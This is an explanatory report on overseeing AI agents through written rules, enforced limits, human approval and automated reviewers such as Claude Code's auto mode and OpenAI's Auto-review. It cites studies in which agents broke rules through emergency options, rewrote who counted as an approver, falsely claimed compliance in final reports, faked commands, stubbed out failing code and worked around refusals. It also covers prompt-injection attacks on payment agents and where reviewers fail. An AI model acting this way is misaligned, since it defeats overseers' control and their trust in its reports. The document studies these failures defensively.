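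The backlog also made each question more disruptive. On an ordinary day, a car that waits a few seconds holds up little traffic, but during the blackout a waiting car could block a fire engine. With *c* that much higher, the cars should have asked only about the riskiest crossings. Some cars also blocked other cars, and a researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular vehicles first. This is hard for assistants who handle each car separately.

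Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is safer depends on how often assistants had stopped cars from making mistakes, and Waymo didn't publish that figure. But its engineers could now decide before the next blackout how a car should handle a dark junction, without a queue of cars waiting.

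## Do people control agents better by writing rules in advance?

A policy architect writes rules for agents in advance, much like writing a rule for dark junctions before the next blackout. Once a rule covers a case, nobody has to watch for it, approve it or wait in a queue for a decision. But the rule has to be good, and when Yan asked ordinary people to write rules in August 2026, they stopped less overreach than people who approved every action by hand.

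### What a policy architect writes

Most rules for agents take one of three forms. An *allow* rule lets the agent act without asking a person, an *ask* rule holds the action until a person decides, and a *never* rule blocks it. Several rules can match the same action, so the software needs an order of priority. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies *never* rules first, then *ask* rules, then *allow* rules, so a *never* rule always overrides the other two.

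A policy architect also sets budgets and decides which systems the agent can reach. These limits are useful because nobody has to foresee how the harm would happen. If the invoice agent can pay out at most $40,000 a day and someone checks the accounts every evening, it can lose at most $40,000 in payments before a person looks. An agent with no access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary in it.

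Someone also has to decide who may change the rules. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate settings for the company, the project, the user, and the user within one project, and an administrator can make it ignore all permission rules except the company's. The invoice firm needs something similar, so that neither the agent nor an employee with a quota of invoices to process can loosen the rule on bank details.

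### Instructions and enforced limits

The firm can put a rule in the agent's instructions, which the model may or may not follow. Or it can build the rule into the software that carries out the agent's requests, which then blocks a forbidden request whatever the model does. Anthropic says written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows". The researcher who lost her emails had given her agent only an instruction.

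| Instruction to the invoice agent | Enforced limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before you change a supplier's bank details." | The supplier database rejects the change until an accountant confirms it | The accountant confirms a fraudulent change |
| "Never add a new supplier." | The agent's account can't create supplier records | A genuine new supplier waits for a person |
| "Pay only invoices that match an order." | The payment software compares supplier, amount and order number, and holds any mismatch | The invoice matches, but the account number is the fraudster's |
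| "Don't spend more than we normally do." | The payment software stops at $40,000 a day | Smaller frauds fit under the limit |
| "Don't promise suppliers anything we can't deliver." | None that ordinary software can check | The agent makes the promise |

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research on public code repositories which found that plain-language files are the most common way developers configure programming agents, and often the only way. Agents follow such files more often than not, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), but they follow some instructions consistently and essentially never follow others. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a deliberately trivial instruction tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session. It found no detectable benefit from shorter files within the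 range of 25 to 500 lines.

Instructions prevent many violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent requests designed to make it break a policy. The agent broke the policy in over 98% of cases when it hadn't seen it, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt. It also refused about 9% of harmless requests. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. Those agents knew the rules but lacked some of the facts needed to apply them. Similarly, an agent can't apply a rule against paying suppliers under investigation if nothing in the supplier's record mentions the investigation.

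Where the agent finds the rule also matters. For *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In some versions the user stated the rule, and in others it appeared only in a company document that the task referred to. In half the runs, they also pushed the agent to finish by telling it at the start not to stop early and sending it back to work up to six times if it did. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over 12 models.

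| | User stated the rule | Rule was in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No push to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Push to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a rule written in a document, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent stopped twice to report this, then released the payment through an option meant for resending payments the bank had returned. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

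These rates are higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a task without breaking a rule. Lee and colleagues tested only open models, whose rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% on document rules under pressure, so the averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Still, firms keep most of their rules in documents. A firm that has to rely on an instruction should at least repeat it in the request.

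### What enforcement adds

To enforce a limit, someone has to turn the written rule into a test that software can run. Shang and colleagues give the example "Each transfer must not exceed $500". The software identifies the transfer tool, reads the amount in the request and compares it with 500. Shang and colleagues built similar tests for restricted records, permitted hours and payments that need two approvals.

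In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money where its policy didn't allow, then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models in a simulated bank. Under the policies that allowed only some recipients, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials. When software checked each transfer against the policy first, there were none in 69,297 trials, and a payment still went through in 25,370 of them.

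Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but he has released the data, so outsiders can recount the transfers. A bigger limitation is that the zero mainly shows that software can compare a recipient with a correct list. All the requests came from attackers, so the results don't show how often the check would block legitimate payments. They also don't show that the bank should have made the 25,370 payments, only that the recipients were on the list. If the invoice agent has already replaced a supplier's account number on the list with a fraudster's, the check will approve the payment, so the firm has to protect the list as well as the payment.

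*SOCpilot* (2026) found much the same when language models planned responses to security incidents. Given identical policy text, the models' unchecked plans broke the rules at different rates. An automatic check brought violations close to zero without reducing how much of the task the plans covered. All the violations the paper counted involved actions that needed approval, which are easy for software to recognise.

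An enforced limit also fails if the agent can switch it off. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the most common way to break a rule was to take an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. One agent used such an option to change who counted as an approver, and its code change then went through. The invoice agent's account shouldn't have emergency options, since the firm can reserve them for a person. The firm also shouldn't audit its limits by reading the agent's summaries. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure to finish, agents falsely claimed in 60 of the final reports that they had complied.

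### When ordinary users write the rules

Yan tested whether people without a technical background could control an agent with rules of their own. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

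One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

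| | Approved every action | Automated review with referral | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time in such a short session. They might save time over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

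The rules performed badly mainly because most of them told the agent to ask instead of deciding the matter in advance. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. Across 245 cases of overreach, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 (66.8%) and refused 66. In total, the rules and the participants blocked 97 of the 245 cases.

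The rules blocked 31 of the 46 cases of overreach they settled (67%), while people in the rules group blocked only 33% of the cases they were prompted to decide. If those people had refused overreach as often as the group that reviewed every action, the rules group would have stopped about 150 cases (61%), slightly more than the other group did.

It's unclear why they approved so much. People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see prompts may have been more lenient to begin with. But that can't explain the overall gap, because the 39.6% also includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Participants knew the automated reviewer asked when it was unsure, so they may have seen its prompts as warnings, whereas their own "ask" rules triggered prompts whether or not anything was wrong. Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

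The categories were also too coarse. "Spending money" covered both the lounge pass and a $35 ride to the airport that the user had requested, so neither an "allow" rule nor a "never" rule could permit the ride and block the pass. Both attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. But people couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". More worryingly, in 24 of 56 cases where people had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain kind of action, they approved it when the assistant asked. They also felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

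Yan ran the study alone, and the day was simulated, so nobody could lose money or privacy. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. The groups also weren't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited more people and assigned all of them to the rules group. But among the initial recruits, only 16 of whom wrote rules, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything was even larger, at 25.0 points. The result probably holds for short sessions with broad categories, but it is weaker evidence about people who refine detailed rules over months.

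### Why these approvers did better than Anthropic's testers

People who approved every action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants also let 94.1% of the necessary actions through, so they weren't just refusing at random. Three differences might explain the gap, though nobody has tested them.

Yan's sessions were short and the agents often overreached, which may have kept people alert. But fatigue can't be the main reason, because Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session.

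The descriptions may have mattered most. People need no technical knowledge to understand "Read your private messages", and they can tell at once whether they want it, whereas a few characters can make a shell command dangerous. If readability is the main reason, policy architects can have the software describe actions by their consequences. An experiment could test this by varying the wording and the frequency of bad requests separately, using the same actions.

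### Rules in daily use

Developers often write rules to get rid of approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had a nearly equivalent rule, such as one allowing any Python program. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had in effect allowed everything.

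An allow rule names a tool, but the danger depends on what the tool does. Anthropic now suspends the broadest allow rules while its automated reviewer is on and restores them if the user switches it off. The reviewer is designed never to approve certain dangerous actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside, and a company can add more rules of this kind. Suspending the user's allow rules is safer, but it means the vendor overrides a policy the user wrote.

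Blocking one action doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He believed it had worked around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent may instead have found an acceptable alternative, and that users often can't tell which has happened. They want permission systems to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The invoice firm could do this with a rule about the result, forbidding payment to any account it hasn't confirmed by telephone. That rule would apply whether the agent changed the supplier's record or made a one-off payment.

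Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent broke no rule, because its permission covered the whole workspace rather than just that project.

### Consistent rules, repeated mistakes

A rule applies in the same way to the first action of the day and the thousandth, and a firm can give it to a hundred agents at little extra cost. But a bad rule can be expensive because it repeats the same mistake every time. Suppose the invoice firm receives ten fraudulent requests for $2,000 each. An accountant who has a 60% chance of catching each request, independently of the others, leaves an average loss of $8,000 and will miss all ten only about once in 9,500 times. A rule with a 60% chance of covering this type of fraud leaves the same average loss, but the firm loses either nothing or the full $20,000.

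The comparison changes if the firm discovers the first loss before the second request arrives. The firm can then correct the rule for every agent at once, so it loses at most $2,000, or $800 on average. An accountant's inattention is much harder to correct. Rules therefore work better the sooner a firm discovers failures, because a fraudster can use the same gap repeatedly until then.

Rules also need a default for cases that nobody foresaw. If the software allows every action that the rules don't cover, the agent can cause harm that the architect didn't think of. If it asks a person to approve these actions, people get prompts again for unusual cases, and if it blocks them, useful work stops. For the invoice agent, it is reasonable to block any such action that involves money, because a supplier can usually wait a day. The software can allow filing by default, because the firm can move a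 document back.

Broad rules are easier to write but leave the software more to interpret. "Never spend money" works only if the software correctly identifies which tools spend money. Yan had a language model sort tools into such categories by their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. These errors didn't affect the participants' results, because Yan had assigned the categories in the participants' simulation by hand.

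### Would trained administrators do better?

No study here compares administrators' rules with those of ordinary users on the same tasks. Technical knowledge alone doesn't seem to prevent overly broad rules, since the people who allowed every Python program were mostly developers, and some OpenAI staff did the same. But these people were interrupting their work to write the rules and wanted the approval prompts to stop. An administrator who never sees the prompts has less reason to write a broad rule and has time to check what it would permit.

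Administrators may also have finer controls than Yan's participants did. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 50.5% already set limits before the agent starts, and 56.1% wanted more detailed controls than their tools offered. But an administrator doesn't know what each user will ask for. A company-wide rule can keep an agent out of the payroll system, but the person who gives the task has to specify that today the agent should change only one project.

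Software could help both groups write narrower rules. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a proposed rule. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those messages and still be asked about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. Yan's suggestion is compatible with this warning if the software only proposes the rule and a person considers it later, away from the work.

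Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send back to them, and how often, before they choose it. An administrator can do this by running a draft rule over the firm's own records of the invoice agent, which takes about 20,000 actions in a month of 20 working days. If the rule would have sent the accountant 600 questions that month, the accountant can expect about 30 a day. If it would have blocked 40 genuine payments, it needs an exception. This test is less useful for finding missing rules, because last month's records contain only frauds that somebody has already tried.

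## Can software do the real-time checking instead of people?

Rules don't cover problems their authors didn't foresee, and people who answer hundreds of approval prompts miss many of those problems too. If nobody checks individual actions, the last safeguard against a harmful action is the judgement of the agent that proposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both add an automated reviewer as a second check, which compares risky actions with what the user asked for.

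### How auto mode decides

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project, and copies of it may exist on the programmer's computer and on a shared server. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its own log, the agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, the agent's requests go through up to four steps:

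1. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. The software first applies any rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt. It then allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can usually undo.
2. A fast filter checks everything else, including the delete command. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
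3. If the filter flags an action, the model goes over the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. It should block this deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the programmer may have meant only the local copies.
4. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the software ends the run.

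The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out the results that tools return, because outsiders can plant instructions in them. Separate software scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

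An agent can also delegate work to a second agent. The second agent treats the first one's instructions as the user's, so everything it does may look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent delegates the work, and the second agent's actions when it returns the work.

### How often it is wrong

A reviewer's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it allows. In March 2026, Anthropic reported both rates, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

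| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Reasoning clears about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, but it also lets through some overreach that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

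Since 17% of 52 is only about nine cases, the true rate could be quite different. For a share *p* observed in *n* cases, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

Auto mode missed 9 of 52 cases of overreach, so its true miss rate may be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is much more certain, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

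These intervals account only for chance. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Software may also miss more of these cases, which would make the real miss rate higher.

At these rates, a reviewer would wrongly block about four of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would let one through about every six working days, or every three to eleven given the uncertainty. Handling the blocked actions would be far less work for people than answering 1,000 prompts, but the firm couldn't rely on the reviewer alone to protect large payments. Anthropic measured these rates mainly on programming work, and they may differ for invoices.

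### What happened in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

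This gap could come entirely from how sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. The safety systems flag all 24 in each mode, but they flag 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes are equally safe. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

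Users chose their own mode, which may have widened the gap. Since March, Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure themselves, so anyone who followed that advice put the work most likely to cause severe harm in the manual group.

Grading by a model adds another possible bias. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authority, found that a model judge mostly agreed with a human but could judge an action to be authorized when the human read the permission more narrowly. Anthropic found much the same error in auto mode's misses. A grader that makes this error will miss some of the overreach that auto mode let through, making auto mode look safer than it is. The session comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, although it doesn't suggest that auto mode makes things worse.

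Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Claude Code's default changed on 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the last week of the month. These changes will make future comparisons harder, because many of the people still approving actions by hand will have chosen to do so.

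### Danger the reviewer can't see

In tests by outside researchers, auto mode did much worse when the danger depended on what the user meant or on what a command would set off.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the goal clear but left open how far the agent could go or how much was at risk. Of the dangerous actions that followed, 81.0% went through (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). About 36% of the dangerous actions, calculated from the published rates, were edits to files inside the project. Auto mode allows these edits without sending them to its reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed them.

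Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests a block was no evidence that an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. They also tested the spring version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since changed. But people often give agents vague instructions, and the person who gave them can say what they were meant to cover, while the reviewer has to infer it.

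*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much auto mode would allow beyond what a task needs. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment to match. The same payment tool could also redirect a different standing payment to a stranger. The researchers generated unnecessary actions like this for 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and tested five safeguards on them. They weighted an irreversible payment 27 times as heavily as a harmless read.

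Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, the most of the five. The other four allowed 8% to 11% when they used the same underlying model. Listing the tools each task needs, with no limit on amounts or recipients, would have allowed 36%. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions that agents were entitled to take for their tasks, while the others refused 5% to 32%. Users would notice these refusals immediately, but might never notice the extra freedom.

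The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which is designed to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. The researchers also relied on their own judgement for 73% of the labels. But the result matters for a payment agent, because the firm fears unnecessary payments. Another of the safeguards, Progent, writes a list of permitted actions for each task and updates it as the agent works. It allowed 10% of the weighted total, and the agent completed as many tasks with it as without it.

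A command's effects can be just as hard to judge from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only those files, while in another a hidden instruction makes it delete the source code too. The command's text is identical in both cases, so neither a person nor a model can tell them apart by reading it alone.

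Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. It gives a separate model a short report of what changed, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They compared Caper with auto mode on 682 project tasks and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. Each of the 102 was paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command.

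| Reviewer | Project tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | — |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better. The tests without a reviewer used different software around the agent, and with only 102 tasks, the gap between 71.6% and 62.7% could be chance. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models.

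A stricter reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had the full conversation but no report of effects, and 1.0% when it had the report. This resembles Hossain and colleagues' finding that people judged requests better when the display explained the consequences. But a trial run works only for effects that software can contain and reverse. The invoice firm could test a change to a supplier's record on a copy of its database, but it can't send a real payment as a trial.

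### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. Codex works in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, and it needs approval only for actions that cross those limits. In the internal sample that Trębacz and colleagues described, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, and the rest stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

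OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same whoever reviews the requests. Those limits reduce the harm a reviewer's mistakes can cause, but the reviewer never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or send the reviewer a request that looks harmless. Willison also favours limits on access over relying on a reviewer. After reading Anthropic's results, he wrote that he wanted to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

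In April, OpenAI reported that its reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach, but it has since replaced that version. In July, Trajectory Labs ran a study, commissioned by Anthropic, that tested both companies' products with malicious instructions hidden in what the agents read. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models with no reviewer. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode. More generally, people who deliberately try to get harmful actions past either company's reviewer sometimes succeed.

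### Can one model check another?

A reviewer built on a similar model may share the agent's blind spots. If an agent misreads "clean up" as permission to delete, a reviewer with similar training may misread it too. In March, auto mode's reviewer ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode missed 17% of the overreach that Claude agents had really attempted, but 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its experiment with 1,053 testers. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but so could chance or planted commands that were easier to recognise.

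Anthropic's main safeguard is to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't mislead it. Using another company's model as the reviewer might also help, though probably less than people hope, because it can correct a misjudgement but can't supply missing information. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, and auto mode still missed most of the hidden harm because the command's text didn't reveal it. Asking the same reviewer again helps even less. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test, auto mode gave the same answer about 95% of the time, so it mostly repeated its mistakes.

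A second objection is that the vendor writes the reviewer's criteria. Anthropic wants fewer interruptions, and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. It also decides how the reviewer interprets consent. The defence is that customers can inspect the default criteria, change what counts as trusted or forbidden, and add their own rules. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, so outsiders can examine it too.

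But Anthropic uses the same two-stage process for every customer, and customers may need different balances between the two kinds of error. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invoice agent's actions is harmful, a bad payment costs $2,000, and sorting out each wrongful block costs $4. By Anthropic's March figures, dropping the reasoning stage and using only the fast filter would prevent another $0.21 of losses per action but add $0.32 in wrongful blocks, so the firm should keep the reasoning stage. If a bad payment costs $20,000, dropping it would prevent another $2.08 of losses per action for the same $0.32, and the firm would do better without it.

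Records can also mislead a reviewer. METR found faked commands in some transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an audit of four programming agents, found a final report that claimed more than hidden tests supported. Auto mode is less exposed to this because it reads the request before the software carries it out, not the agent's account afterwards. People who audit the reviewer should likewise use logs from the software that executes requests. Even an accurate log can mislead them if it records the command but not its effects.

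### The work left for people

People still have to set the criteria. Anthropic lets organisations specify which code repositories, storage and web domains the reviewer should treat as trusted. An organisation's own rules take precedence over the reviewer, so the invoice firm's "ask" rule on bank details would apply even to a change the reviewer classed as harmless.

Misses are found only among the actions the reviewer allowed, so someone also has to check those. To measure a miss rate of about 17% to within three percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 600 confirmed cases of overreach. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, the invoice agent would take 600 working days to produce that many. Planting harmful requests that the software won't carry out is much faster, but it covers only the kinds of harm the auditor thinks of.

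Users need a way to appeal when the reviewer blocks something legitimate. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, according to Anthropic. The agent often finds another way, but some cases need a person. For example, a user with a good reason to send secrets outside the company has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Whoever hears appeals has to examine them carefully, because people in Yan's study approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer referred to them.

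Finally, someone has to decide when to suspend the reviewer, preferably by a rule set in advance. Suppose the invoice firm plants 50 harmful requests a month and suspends the reviewer if it misses 15 or more. If the true miss rate is 17%, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once in five years. If the rate rises to 40%, the firm has about a 95% chance of suspending the reviewer within a month. While the firm finds out what the reviewer is missing, it can hold payments and let the agent keep filing documents. It shouldn't send all 1,000 daily actions back to the accountant.

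## What do people contribute, and lose, as strategic partners of agents?

An automated reviewer can stop the invoice agent from making a forbidden payment, but it can't determine whether paying early is a good idea, so the strategic partner has to decide that.

The partner first chooses the problem. If the firm loses more money to duplicate orders than to late payments, an agent that speeds up payments solves the wrong problem. The partner also sets priorities, because goals conflict. Paying early earns discounts but uses cash the firm may need for wages. The partner then sets acceptance criteria, the conditions a result has to meet, such as "98% of invoices paid by the due date, and at least $100,000 left in the account every Friday". Before work starts, the partner questions the agent's plan. A month later, they compare the results with the criteria and decide how much autonomy the agent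 keeps.

All of this concerns *what* the agent should achieve. The partner lets the agent decide *how*, for example which invoices to match first. But some methods have consequences of their own. The agent could collect every early-payment discount by paying before anyone has confirmed that the goods arrived. A partner who objects to this has to rule it out in the acceptance criteria, because it won't show up in the discount figures.

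### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and Claude Code divide these decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

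On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, which is broadly right, although Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions.

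The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, regardless of job title. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python. The accountant tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches a case the script gets wrong.

Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. A session counted only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

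Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Programming experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the finished work. The study left out runs without a user present, in which people probably make fewer of the decisions.

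### One engineer and a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Sumner moved Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work, so this is again a company's report on itself. Willison independently checked one part of the account. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the new version is in real use.

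Sumner ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The agents added just over a million lines. At two seconds a line, one person would need 560 hours to read them all, more than twice the 264 hours in 11 days.

His own work was mostly strategic. He chose the problem, a recurring class of memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler catches. He decided to convert everything at once and keep the program's design unchanged. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. While the agents worked, he read their output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

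He also had excellent acceptance criteria. Bun already had tests containing over a million checks, and they were written in a different language from both the old and new versions, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner required every test to pass on every supported platform, and confirmed that the tests were running. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days, so most of the 11 days were spent getting it to work.

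When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, the agents met the literal request by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They had also begun writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within hours.

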